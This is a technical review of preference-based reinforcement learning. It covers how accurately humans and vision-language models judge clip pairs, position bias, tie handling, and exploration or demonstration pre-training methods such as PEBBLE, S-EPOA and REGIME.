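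In a second test, the labellers gave 20 answers in each of three runs per method. They found it easier to tell clips apart when the selection method favoured pairs showing different skills. People apparently benefit when the agent can show several recognisable behaviours, although this test too was small and used the researchers as judges.

Mu and colleagues also built a scripted teacher that imitates human uncertainty. It answers at random if the returns of the two full trajectories differ by less than a set fraction of the agent's recent average return. Like the thresholds of the Skip and Equal teachers in B-Pref, this margin is smaller for weaker agents. With a fraction of 0.3, the margin is 150 points for an agent that recently averaged 500 and 6 points for one that averaged 20.

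### What vision-language models can tell

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models as judges because a model can answer thousands of queries. In the three studies that follow, the models compared single images, not video clips. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used still images because models were less reliable with video in visually complex settings. A still image can show how far a drawer is open but not how fast a robot is running.

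Wang and colleagues used a two-stage prompt. The model first described and compared two images, then read its own description and chose the first image, the second, or neither. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress. As the difference grew, correct answers generally became more common, and wrong and "no preference" answers became less common. The pattern was clearest in balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal. In all seven tasks, the model gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The researchers used Gemini-Pro for every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and they used GPT-4V instead.

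Agents trained on these answers matched or beat agents trained on correct preferences in six of the seven tasks. But two images from an untrained agent would nearly always fall in the group with the smallest difference, where the model was least reliable. Wang and colleagues also built their system on PEBBLE, in which the agent explores before the first query, so the model probably never had to judge a completely untrained agent.

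Müller and Kudenko tested two smaller models that can run on a single graphics card. They used Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) to judge images from four Meta-World tasks and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) to judge images from three tasks in a simulated kitchen. For each task, they took 100 images from expert runs and showed the model all 10,000 ordered pairs, so each pair of different images appeared in both orders.

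| Task (model) | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button (Ovis2) | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open window (Ovis2) | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open drawer (Ovis2) | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open door (Ovis2) | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Open microwave (Qwen3-VL) | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 75.3% |
| Turn on burner (Qwen3-VL) | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 70.2% |
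| Flip light switch (Qwen3-VL) | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60.4% |

The accuracy excludes "no preference" answers. A judge that always chose the same position would score 49.5%, and Ovis2 scored slightly lower than that on the drawer and door tasks. It chose the second image at least 80% of the time in every task. In 100 of the 10,000 comparisons, the two images are identical, and Ovis2 still picked a winner between identical images in the button and window tasks.

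These images came from experts who completed the tasks, so in many pairs one image showed an untouched object and the other showed it at its goal. An untrained agent would produce few such pairs. The correct answer would usually depend on which image showed the gripper slightly closer to the handle, and accuracy would probably be lower.

Chen and colleagues compared eight vision-language models on ten tasks, including four in the video game Minecraft. They also tested CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches text. Each task had 100 pairs of images, and the second image was better in half of them.

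| Model | Lowest accuracy on a task | Highest accuracy on a task | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 70% | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 81% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52% | 90% | 67% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 53% | 79% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | 76% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 50% | 85% | 59% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32% | 69% | 53% |
| CLIP | 7% | 67% | 51% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 50% | 54% | 51% |

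Gemma scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks. Random guessing would score exactly 50 out of 100 on only about 8% of tasks, so Gemma probably gave the same answer every time. The scoring can't distinguish position bias from caution, because it counts "unsure" as "the second image is not better".

On the drawer task, CLIP chose the better image only 7% of the time, far worse than guessing. A reward model trained on its choices would learn to reward keeping the drawer shut.

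The results also depend on the prompt. Gemini scored 73% on the ball-pushing task when asked for a label straight away, 61% when it first explained its choice, and 87% when it described each image before comparing them. Phi-3.5 scored 90% on the Minecraft cow-milking task when asked, yes or no, whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal. It scored 58% when asked which image achieved the goal better, with a third answer for "unsure" or "no difference". Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how well the prompts suited each model.

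None of the three studies tested a frontier model from 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The strongest judge in Chen and colleagues' comparison dates from late 2024, and Müller and Kudenko deliberately chose small models. The trend in Wang and colleagues' results may still hold for newer models, since even a better model can't find progress in two images that show none.

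The accuracy a judge needs depends on how the agent uses its answers. In the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program of fixed accuracy, and learning became faster once at least 60% of the answers were correct. Their agents also received the true reward for success, and used the learned reward only as a hint that cannot change which policy is best. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned reward directly to the true one, errors did more harm. This interfered with learning in the burner task, although 70% of the model's answers had been correct in the accuracy test.

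### How position bias becomes an error in the reward

If a program shows the judge two images that each show a trembling gripper and a closed drawer, the best answer is "no preference". A judge with a strong habit of choosing the second image will still choose it. The program will store this choice as an ordinary preference because nothing distinguishes it from a real one, so the reward model learns to favour whatever the second image shows.

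The effect of this habit depends on how the program orders the images. If the order is random, the habit favours each image equally often, and the errors average out over many answers. Müller and Kudenko point out that repeated pairs with contradictory labels push the predicted rewards towards zero. This didn't matter much in their method, which only needs the rewards to be in the right order.

If the order of the clips follows a pattern, the errors add up. For example, if a program always showed the older clip first, a judge that favours the second position would seem to prefer whatever the agent had done most recently. The reward model would then reward the agent for continuing the new behaviour, whether it was good or bad.

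Random order prevents this but still discards most of the information in the answers. If a judge picks the second image without looking 90% of the time and answers correctly the other 10%, then with random ordering it picks the better image 55% of the time. That gives 0.007 bits per answer about which image is better. A program that takes position into account can get 0.052 bits per answer from the same judge, because the judge picks the first image only when it has looked and that image is better.

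Müller and Kudenko's counts suggest that this could help in some tasks. In the window task, they imply that Ovis2 was right roughly 90% of the time when it chose the first image, but only 52% of the time when it chose the second. In the drawer task, however, it was right only about a third of the time when it chose the first image, so answers that go against the model's habit are not always reliable.

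A simpler remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and keep the answer only if it picks the same image both times. Two identical images can never pass this test if the judge always picks the second position. The test discards many answers when the judge is strongly biased. In the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times. A pair passes only if the judge chooses the first image in one of the two orders, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs (13%) could have passed.

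Chen and colleagues apply a similar check to a network trained on the model's answers. The network compares the agent's current image with an earlier one, in both orders, and the agent gets a reward or penalty only if the two results agree. Their training data records "unsure" as a win for the first image, so the network may learn to favour the first of any two similar images. Without the check, the agent could then earn a reward for doing nothing. Removing the check noticeably reduced performance across tasks.

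### Forced choices, ties and skips

A judge who can't see a meaningful difference between two clips needs a way to say so. The best option depends on what is wrong with the pair.

| Pair of clips | Forced choice | Tie | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | A guess with little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Different, but not in any way that matters | A guess that can distort the reward | Teaches that the difference doesn't matter | No effect |
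| Both fail, but one comes closer | A correct answer teaches something about partial progress | Wrongly teaches that partial progress has no value | Loses the information |

Forced guesses about irrelevant differences average out slowly. Suppose a judge must choose a clip from each of ten pairs in which the gripper drifts left in one clip and right in the other. If the judge guesses, the answers have about a one in three chance of splitting at least as unevenly as seven to three. In the Bradley-Terry model, a seven-to-three split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, although the true gap is zero, as a single tie would have indicated.

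Even a judge who is always right can mislead the reward model when forced to choose. Suppose two clips show a fallen robot, and one earns 0.01 more reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would prefer the better clip 50.25% of the time. The perfect scripted teacher prefers it every time, so the reward model learns a much larger gap. This may explain why the teachers that declared ties or skipped queries did better than the perfect teacher on the four-legged walker in B-Pref, though the benchmark didn't test this explanation.

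This result has limits as evidence about untrained agents. In that comparison, Lee and colleagues gave every agent unsupervised exploration before the first query, so the robots' behavior already varied somewhat. The scripted teachers also declared a tie or skipped a query only when their rule called for it, whereas a person may do so out of boredom or uncertainty and may miss small signs of progress.

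Queries can be well chosen even if many of them end in ties. Lee and colleagues counted ties on the four-legged walker with a budget of 2,000 queries. Selecting pairs about which the reward model was uncertain led to more ties than other methods, but also to better agents. They suggest that these queries were more informative even though the teacher often had no preference.

A "no preference" option helps only if the judge uses it properly. Gemini-Pro used it less as the difference between images grew, as it should. Ovis2 hardly used it at all. Qwen3-VL used it between 563 and 707 times per task, although only 100 of the pairs were true ties. Some of the other pairs may have differed too little for anyone to see. The option's usefulness also depends on how the program treats the answer. Wang and colleagues discard these pairs, so the reward model can't learn from them which differences don't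 matter.

### The missing test of human judges

None of these experiments measured how accurately people judge clips from untrained agents. Mu and colleagues don't describe the agents that produced their clips, the model tests used expert images or sorted pairs by progress, and B-Pref used programs as judges. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged clips from untrained policies, but the comparison with scripted answers covered whole training runs, so it doesn't isolate the contractors' accuracy on those first clips.

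The experiment would need about 780 answers per task to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing. At three to five seconds each, this is 40 to 65 minutes of judging. The judges should come from outside the research team, and several of them should see the same pairs. If their answers don't match the true reward, they are probably applying a different standard if they agree with each other, and guessing if they don't. Running the test both with a forced choice and with "tie" and "can't tell" buttons would also show whether people use these buttons on the right pairs. Vision-language models could judge the same pairs in both orders, which would give the first direct comparison between people and models on the behaviour that is hardest to assess.

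## Exploring without a reward before the first query

Before the first query, the agent can explore using a reward that a program computes from the states it visits, so that the first clips show more than random movements. Researchers call this unsupervised pre-training. It takes simulation time but requires no work from the judge.

The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts these self-generated, or intrinsic, rewards into three groups. Curiosity rewards typically push the agent towards things it can't yet predict, coverage rewards towards a wide range of states, and skill-discovery rewards towards a set of distinct behaviours. PEBBLE, the best-known preference-based learning method with pre-training, uses a coverage reward.

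### How PEBBLE rewards new states

PEBBLE trains the agent to maximise state entropy, a measure of how widely the visited states are spread. A robot that spends similar amounts of time in many positions has higher state entropy than one that lies in one spot. State entropy is the average of −ln p(s) over the visited states, where p(s) is the density of visits around state s.

The program doesn't know p(s), but it can estimate it from the distances between stored states. Suppose the replay buffer holds N states, each described by q numbers, and the k-th nearest neighbour of state s lies at distance d. A ball of radius d around s then contains about k of the N states. Its volume is c·d^q, where c depends only on q. This gives

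p(s) ≈ k / (N · c · d^q), so −ln p(s) ≈ q · ln d + ln(N · c / k).

At any moment, only d differs between states, so PEBBLE drops the constants and uses ln d as the reward.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, which is random at first, and the program stores every state in the buffer.
2. For each state, the program finds the distance to the k-th nearest stored state and takes its logarithm.
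3. It divides this reward by a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect more of this reward.
5. After 10,000 steps, the intrinsic reward stops. The program draws the first pairs of segments from the buffer, the judge compares them, and the reward model starts to learn.

An invented example shows how the reward works. The buffer holds 1,000 states with two numbers each, and k is 3.

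| State | Distances to the three nearest states | Reward (ln of the third) | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a cluster | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.38 |
| Isolated | 0.6, 1.1, 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.00024 |
| The isolated state after three more visits nearby | 0.03, 0.06, 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.095 |

The isolated state's third-nearest neighbour is 40 times further away than the clustered state's, so the estimated density around the isolated state is 1,600 times lower. The isolated state earns 3.69 more reward, and the policy learns to go there. After three more visits, most of that advantage is gone, so the agent has a reason to explore elsewhere.

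Step 3 keeps the scale of the reward steady as the buffer fills. If the standard deviation in the example were 1.5, the first two rewards would become −2.0 and 0.46. The division doesn't change which of two states has the higher reward.

### The hand-over to the judge's reward

During pre-training, the agent learns to seek novelty. The algorithm behind PEBBLE trains a policy network and a Q-network, which predicts how much reward will follow from each action. Because the Q-network learned to predict rewards for novelty, its predictions don't apply to the task the agent must learn next, so PEBBLE resets it after pre-training and keeps only the policy.

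*RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from judges who make mistakes, reports a marked drop in performance when pre-training ends and training on the learned reward begins. The new Q-network learns from a reward model trained on only a few answers, some of them wrong. The Q-network then misguides the policy and can erase what the policy gained during pre-training.

*RIME* addresses this by also training the reward model during pre-training to predict the intrinsic reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The agent can then keep its policy, Q-network and reward model, because all three are consistent when the learned reward replaces the intrinsic one. In the paper's experiments, this made the drop smaller and the recovery faster. However, the reward model starts out giving higher rewards to unusual states, so the judge's answers have to correct this where it conflicts with the task.

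Recent papers still use state-entropy exploration. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) adds a state-entropy reward to an on-policy method because nothing else guides the policy before the reward model has learned anything. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains reward models on a vision-language model's answers, also begins with an entropy warm-up that neither trains nor uses a reward model.

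### What pre-training achieved

The PEBBLE paper tested the method on three simulated tasks, in which a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a running "cheetah" had to move forward. Each setting had ten runs. PEBBLE received 1,400, 700 or 400 answers from a perfect scripted teacher.

The baseline, Preference PPO, was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm. It received either 1,400 or 2,100 answers. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE performed about as well as its underlying algorithm did when trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers.

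That comparison is weak evidence for pre-training, because the two methods also use their data differently. The ablation on the four-legged robot is better evidence, because Lee, Smith and Abbeel added one component at a time and kept the number of queries at 1,400. The agent learned faster and finished with a higher score with both pre-training and relabelling than with relabelling alone. They attribute this to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour, which led to a better reward model. The same pre-training also improved Preference PPO.

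The pre-training lasted only 10,000 steps, which is five minutes of behaviour at the speed of the videos that Mu and colleagues showed their labellers (50 steps in 1.5 seconds). Those steps yield 200 non-overlapping segments of 50 steps, or 19,900 possible pairs. In the B-Pref benchmark, PEBBLE's walking agents trained for 20,000 to 30,000 steps between rounds of queries, so exploration delayed the first query by less than one such interval.

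### Are better queries the reason?

Having clips that are easier to judge can't explain any of the agents' improvement in these experiments, because the perfect scripted teacher labels every pair correctly, however hard the pair would be for a person.

Better queries could still have helped in other ways. Comparisons of very different clips carry more information, and a varied pool should contain fewer near-ties, where a perfect teacher must still pick one clip and that choice misleads the reward model.

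Pre-training could also speed up learning in two ways that don't depend on better queries. The agent starts task training with a policy that already moves around, and it has a buffer of varied experience to learn from once the reward model has scored it.

Preference PPO is on-policy, so it can't keep training the policy on the exploratory data. Its improvement must therefore come from the queries, the starting policy or both.

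According to *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents pre-trained with an intrinsic reward can adapt quickly when later given a task with an ordinary reward. No judge takes part in that kind of training, so the benefit can't come from queries, which makes it independent evidence for the value of the starting policy.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues partly controlled for the head start that pre-training can give. They gave every method the same kind of pre-training, including the agents that learned from the true reward, so a high score relative to those agents doesn't come from that advantage. But because no agent in that comparison went without pre-training, we can't tell from it how much pre-training helped or why.

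A cleaner experiment would vary the three ingredients separately. For each task, one agent would explore for 10,000 steps and another would act at random for 10,000 steps. Each training run would then combine the following:

- first queries with clips from the exploring agent or from the random one
- a starting policy that has been through pre-training or a new one
- a training buffer filled by the exploring agent or by the random one

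This makes eight combinations. The most informative run would show clips from the exploring agent to the teacher but train a new policy on random experience. If that policy did as well as full PEBBLE, the gain would come from the queries. If it did no better than an agent without any exploration, the gain would have to come from the policy or the buffer.

With ten runs per combination, the experiment would need 80 runs for each task. It would compare 40 runs with 40 others for each ingredient, so it could detect an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. A comparison of ten runs with ten others can reliably detect only effects about twice that size. Repeating the experiment with people, or with a teacher that makes more errors on close pairs, would show how much benefit comes from making pairs easier to judge.

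The PEBBLE ablation turns exploration on or off as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effects of the first queries, the varied buffer and practice at moving. The size of the first batch also limits what its clips can contribute. In B-Pref, the first round of queries on the walking tasks was a tenth of the budget, and later rounds included clips the agent had produced while learning the task. But five minutes of practice probably doesn't teach a robot to move well, so the queries and the varied buffer are more plausible explanations for PEBBLE's result than they would be after long training.

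### Varied states can still give similar clips

State entropy measures the spread of all visited states together, but a judge compares individual clips, which can look alike even if the agent goes everywhere.

Suppose a robot spends a quarter of its time in each of the four corners of a room, so its state entropy is 2 bits. If it divides every clip equally among the corners, any two clips contain the same states, perhaps in a different order, and have the same total reward for any reward that depends only on the corner. Comparing them then can't show which corner the judge prefers. If the robot instead picks one corner at random and stays there for the whole clip, its state entropy is still 2 bits, but two random clips show different corners 75% of the time.

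A robot can also cover many states by lying on its back and waving its legs through every possible angle, but the clips would all look much the same to a person comparing them. Mu and colleagues argue that earlier pre-training methods often have this problem and fail to produce behaviours that people can tell apart.

Skill discovery tries to produce such behaviours directly. The policy receives an extra input z, the skill, which stays fixed while the agent acts. Different values of z should lead to different behaviour. The usual objective is the mutual information between states and skills, which measures how much a skill reveals about the states the agent will visit:

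I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s | z).

H(s) is the state entropy, and H(s | z) is the entropy within a single skill. The robot that stays in one corner per clip has one skill for each corner, so H(s | z) is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits. The robot that always tours the room behaves the same way under every skill, so H(s | z) is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

To turn this objective into a reward, the program needs the probability of each state under each skill. It doesn't know this probability, so it trains a model q(s | z) on the agent's own data to estimate it. The reward for a state is then

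ln q(s | z) − ln p(s).

The first term rewards states that are typical of the current skill, and the second rewards states that are rare overall. Since q is only an estimate, the average of this reward is a lower bound on the true mutual information. In the example with four corners, the robot earns ln(1/0.25), or 1.39, for being in the corner that belongs to its skill. If the model gives a wrong corner a probability of 0.01, going there earns ln(0.01/0.25), or −3.22.

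### S-EPOA's pre-training

Mu and colleagues used a method of this kind, called APS, in S-EPOA. A skill is a vector of ten numbers, scaled to length 1. A network turns each state into another such vector, and the agent earns more reward when the state's vector points in the same direction as the skill. Another term rewards coverage, much as in PEBBLE, but it uses the logarithm of 1 plus the average distance to the nearest neighbours. This term is therefore zero for a state identical to its neighbours, while PEBBLE's logarithm would go to minus infinity.

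Mu and colleagues multiplied the coverage term by five to encourage exploration. The skill term ranges only from −1 to 1, while the coverage term can go up to 5.5 because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. S-EPOA's agents therefore still have a strong incentive to cover many states, so skill discovery adds to coverage rather than replacing it.

When the queries begin, the judge can compare clips from different skills. The agent also needs a skill to start from, so a small network learns to predict how much reward each skill earns under the current reward model. The program scores 50 random skills with this network and continues with the highest-scoring one. Early answers can then help the agent choose among behaviours it already has, before it learns any new ones. In principle, a knock-out tournament could find the best of 50 skills with only 49 answers from a perfect judge.

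In an ablation with a four-legged robot learning to run, pre-training clearly improved performance, both with S-EPOA's own rule for choosing pairs and with ordinary ensemble disagreement. Mu and colleagues attribute this to more diverse behaviour, which they say led to a better reward model. Their scripted teacher answers at random when two trajectories earn similar rewards, so pre-training could also have helped here by making the pairs easier to judge.

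The starting policy is an equally good explanation, though. The agents with pre-training had practised for a million steps before the first query, while the others started with a randomly initialised policy. The ablation shows that a long period of skill discovery is better than no pre-training. It didn't include agents with state-entropy pre-training, so it doesn't show that distinct skills are better than wide coverage.

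A related problem with the comparison to other methods is that S-EPOA was pre-trained for 500,000 steps on some tasks and a million on others, which is 56 to 111 times PEBBLE's 9,000. At the speed of the labelling videos, PEBBLE's pre-training would last about four and a half minutes and S-EPOA's several hours.

S-EPOA also outperformed its competitors on the running task when the scripted teacher was perfect. Mu and colleagues credit the choice of easily distinguishable skills, but a perfect teacher doesn't need distinguishable clips, so the advantage must come from something else, such as more informative comparisons or the longer practice.

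Replacing APS with two other skill-discovery methods, DIAYN and CIC, gave similar results, which suggests that the details of the skill objective matter little on this task. DIAYN trains a network to predict the skill from the state, and rewards the agent when the prediction is right. A weakness of this approach is that the network receives exact joint angles, so it may distinguish two skills by a difference of a few degrees that nobody would notice on video. Mu and colleagues mention newer methods, LSD and METRA, that tie differences between skills to the distance travelled through the state space. These should favour differences that are easier to see.

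### S-EPOA compared with SURF

Mu and colleagues also varied the number of queries and compared S-EPOA with SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that gets more training data from each answer. SURF cuts shorter clips from the judged segments and adds artificial labels to pairs when the reward model is already confident about them. S-EPOA uses both techniques too, so the two methods differ mainly in pre-training and in how they choose pairs.

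| Queries | S-EPOA, average return (± spread) | SURF, average return (± spread) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 ± 39 | 404 ± 116 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 464 ± 37 | 438 ± 96 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 507 ± 19 | 488 ± 22 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 569 ± 197 | 468 ± 23 | 100 |

S-EPOA has the higher average in every row, and with 500 queries it scores about as well as SURF does with 1,000. Its lead shrinks as the number of queries rises from 500 to 2,000, which would be expected if pre-training helps most when answers are scarce.

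If the spread is the standard deviation over five runs, as in the paper's learning curves, the lead in each row is between 0.6 and 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The same method leads in all four rows, which adds some support, but the evidence for an advantage is still modest.

S-EPOA's spread at 10,000 queries is ten times as large as at 2,000, although more answers should normally make runs more alike. Some runs must have ended far above the others, so the average of 569 is a poor guide to what a single run would achieve. SURF's average fell by 20 points when it received five times as many answers. The teacher's random answers to close pairs may have limited what SURF could learn, but the experiments in the table don't test this.

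### Exploring first, then asking everything at once

PEBBLE and S-EPOA explore before the first query and then alternate between queries and training. REGIME, the algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, finishes exploring and builds its whole pool before the judge answers any queries. It measures coverage by differences between two policies' features, not by distances between states.

1. The program learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. This may take many trajectories, but no answers.
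2. It uses the model to predict the average features of any policy, such as distance travelled or torso height.
3. It keeps a matrix Σ that records which feature differences the chosen pairs already cover. At the start, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.
4. It finds the two policies with the largest value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x, where x is the difference between their average features. It then adds x xᵀ to Σ and repeats this step until it has N pairs of policies.
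5. It runs each pair in the real environment and records one trajectory from each policy.
6. The judge compares all N pairs of trajectories.
7. The program fits the reward weights to the answers and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

A small example shows why step 4 produces variety. Suppose the agent has four policies, with average distance and torso height of (10, 0) for going right, (−10, 0) for going left, (0, 1) for standing and (0, 0) for lying down. For simplicity, Σ starts as the identity matrix. The highest-scoring first pair is right against left, with x = (20, 0) and a score of 400.

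After the first query, the entry for distance in Σ is 401, so going right against going left now scores only 0.998. Standing against lying down scores 1, and going right against standing scores 1.25. The program picks going right against standing (going left against standing would score the same), so the second query already involves torso height. Without the matrix, the program would have chosen right against left again. With the much larger starting multiple that the guarantee below requires, it would repeat the first pair many times before switching.

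Zhan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the best available one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of answers is at least of the order of

κ² B² R⁴ H⁵ d² ln(1/δ) / ε²,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, H the number of steps in a trajectory, and R and B are upper limits on the size of the features and of the weights. The formula assumes that Σ starts as 4HR² times the identity matrix, the smallest multiple the proof allows. Halving the permitted error ε requires four times as many answers, and so does doubling the number of features.

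The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance, that the judge answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that some procedure can learn the environment accurately without a reward.

The quantity κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge prefers one trajectory of a pair. It grows exponentially with the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. κ² grows 46-fold when that maximum rises from 3 to 5, and about 21,000-fold when it rises from 5 to 10. Pairs with very large reward gaps reveal little about the exact weights, and REGIME can't avoid them because it chooses its pairs without knowing the reward.

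For this problem, Zhan and colleagues propose a variant in which the judge compares two actions in the same state. The bound then depends on how much reward a single wrong action can lose, which is often far less than the total reward of a trajectory. However, the judge's task is harder, because comparing two actions requires knowing what would happen after each one if the best policy were followed from then on.

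### What the separation saves

Earlier algorithms with guarantees of this kind required a judgement in every round of exploration, so they used up judgements while the agent was still learning how its environment works. For an environment with S states and A actions per state, the main method that Zhan and colleagues compare against needs on the order of (S²·A·d + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs and as many judgements. REGIME needs the same number of pairs but only on the order of κ²d²/ε² judgements.

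With 1,000 states, four actions, ten features and a maximum total reward of 3, the bound on the number of answers is roughly 800 times lower for REGIME. This ratio compares two proofs that leave out constants, so it doesn't predict how many fewer answers would be needed in practice. The bound is lower because nobody has to judge the many trajectories needed to explore a large environment.

The separation also has practical advantages. Nobody has to wait for the agent between questions, and many people can answer at the same time. Researchers can change the settings of the later training without asking the judges for more answers. If a different task uses the same features, researchers can reuse the trajectories and collect new answers.

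Christiano and colleagues found that agents did badly when all the queries came at the beginning of training, which seems to contradict this approach. They explain that the agent later visited different states, where the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising this partial reward led to bizarre behaviour. But their early clips came from agents that had hardly learned anything, whereas REGIME is designed to record trajectories from any policy that adds something new, including policies that a trained agent might later use. The two results are compatible if performance depends on whether the pool covers the final agent's behaviour rather than on when the queries are made.

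That condition is hard to meet for a complex robot, so most practical methods keep querying people as the agent improves. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proposes a compromise. Its algorithm uses randomness to explore, collects a batch of trajectory pairs, and selects the most informative comparisons by the same kind of experimental design as REGIME. People can answer each batch in parallel, and their answers can inform the next one. The method has theoretical guarantees and avoids the heaviest computations of some earlier algorithms. In the paper's experiments, it was competitive with learning from the true reward and needed few queries.

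### Large spaces, irrelevant novelty and real robots

Covering the state space becomes much harder with each number added to a state's description. Dividing each number into ten ranges gives 10,000 combinations for four numbers, as many as PEBBLE has pre-training steps, and ten billion for ten numbers. An agent can therefore visit only a tiny part of a realistic state space, and which part it visits depends on the distance measure and on what its body can easily do.

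REGIME has a similar difficulty. The number of answers it requires doesn't grow with the number of states, but in the bound above, the number of trajectories grows with the square of the number of states. Zhan and colleagues give another version for environments whose dynamics are linear in the known features. Its bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the number of trajectories grows at least as fast as the fifth power of the number of features, so doubling the features requires at least 32 times as many trajectories.

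Distances between raw camera images are nearly useless, since a change in lighting can alter more pixels than a moving gripper. APT, another coverage method in the 2022 survey, measures distances between learned features of the images instead. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem in B-Pref by giving their agents compact readings of the robot and its surroundings. They also used rewards that show gradual progress. They point out that images and rare rewards would add difficulties, so the benchmark is no evidence that a few minutes of exploration would be enough with either.

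Novelty may also have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a robot arm should open a drawer, and the relevant neighbour in the buffer shows the drawer closed and the gripper 0.5 units from its current position. Pulling the drawer open by 0.1 raises the distance to that neighbour from 0.50 to 0.51, and the reward by only 0.02. Moving the gripper another 0.5 units through empty air instead adds 0.69, so at this stage the agent earns far more by moving its arm than by opening the drawer.

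Opening the drawer becomes more rewarding as the agent runs out of new gripper positions. Once the neighbour is only 0.05 away, opening the drawer by 0.1 adds 0.80 to the reward. Rewarding coverage can therefore lead the agent to the drawer eventually, but the agent may first spend a long time on movements that are irrelevant to the judge. B-Pref gave its agents 500 to 2,000 queries for walking and 10,000 to 20,000 for manipulation, after the same amount of pre-training. We would expect manipulation to need more queries if brief exploration rarely moves the objects that matter, though it may also be harder for other reasons.

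A skill-discovery agent can have the same problem. It may learn to wave the arm in ten directions that a judge can easily tell apart. If the drawer stays closed in all of them, the comparisons still can't show that the judge wants it open.

Exploration can also be dangerous on a real robot. A coverage reward is highest in states the agent has rarely visited, which may include falling down the stairs or driving an arm into the table, and no judge has yet marked these as bad. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* warns of undesirable behaviour during the warm-up for this reason, and keeps the warm-up only because its experiments run in simulation. Without the warm-up, the cold-start problem would have returned, because the agent collects only one new trajectory per training round and would have had to learn from a nearly empty buffer.

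## Starting from demonstrations, existing data or a pretrained model

An exploring agent needs no recorded data, but it may spend its time on movements unrelated to the task. Often a more relevant starting point is available, such as a person who can perform the task, recordings of earlier robots, or a model that already behaves sensibly. These options differ in what the judge sees first and in the resources they require.

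| Starting material | What the judge compares first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Clips of an imitating agent, or pairs about what the demonstrations left open | Time of someone who can do the task |
| Recordings of poor behaviour | Clips of an agent that has already trained on them | Robot or simulator time |
| A large store of mixed behaviour | Segments picked from the store | Collecting the store, and computing time to search it |
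| Answers from an earlier judge | Clips of policies that could still be the best | Correcting for the earlier judge's errors |
| A learned model of the environment | Imagined clips | Data to train the model, and its prediction errors |
| A pretrained language model | Two fluent answers to one prompt | Generating enough answers to find a real contrast |

### Demonstrations

*Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to the method of Christiano and colleagues. The agent first learned to imitate recorded human play, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. The first clips therefore showed some knowledge of the game instead of random play. Without access to the game score, the combined method beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine Atari games and reached superhuman performance in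 two. As with PEBBLE's exploration, the demonstrations improved both the starting policy and the first queries, so the overall scores don't show how much the queries contributed.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, used demonstrations to help choose which comparisons to ask for. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It uses demonstrations to estimate which weights are more probable, then chooses comparisons to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

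The learner from the earlier example thinks a judge is equally likely to want a robot to go right or left. A person then gives a demonstration by steering the robot 5 m to the right. DemPref multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(β · R), where R is the demonstration's total reward under that candidate and β sets how much to trust the demonstrator. R is 5 under "right" and −5 under "left". The probability of "right" rises from 50% to 88% with β = 0.2, but only to 55% with β = 0.02, the usual setting in the paper.

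At 88%, comparing a pair that differs by 3 m provides 0.35 bits of information, down from 0.72 bits before the demonstration. A question about something the demonstration didn't settle, such as how much energy a metre is worth, may now be more informative.

The demonstration should come first because a program that starts with questions may ask about things the demonstration would have settled. If the questions were fixed in advance, the order would not affect the total information. Bıyık and colleagues use this argument to prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof is clear for a single query but less secure for a long series, because DemPref plans only one question ahead.

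The researchers simulated 100 users on each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 queries. The learned weights were slightly but consistently closer to the true ones when the demonstration came before the queries. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than the order, especially during the first few queries.

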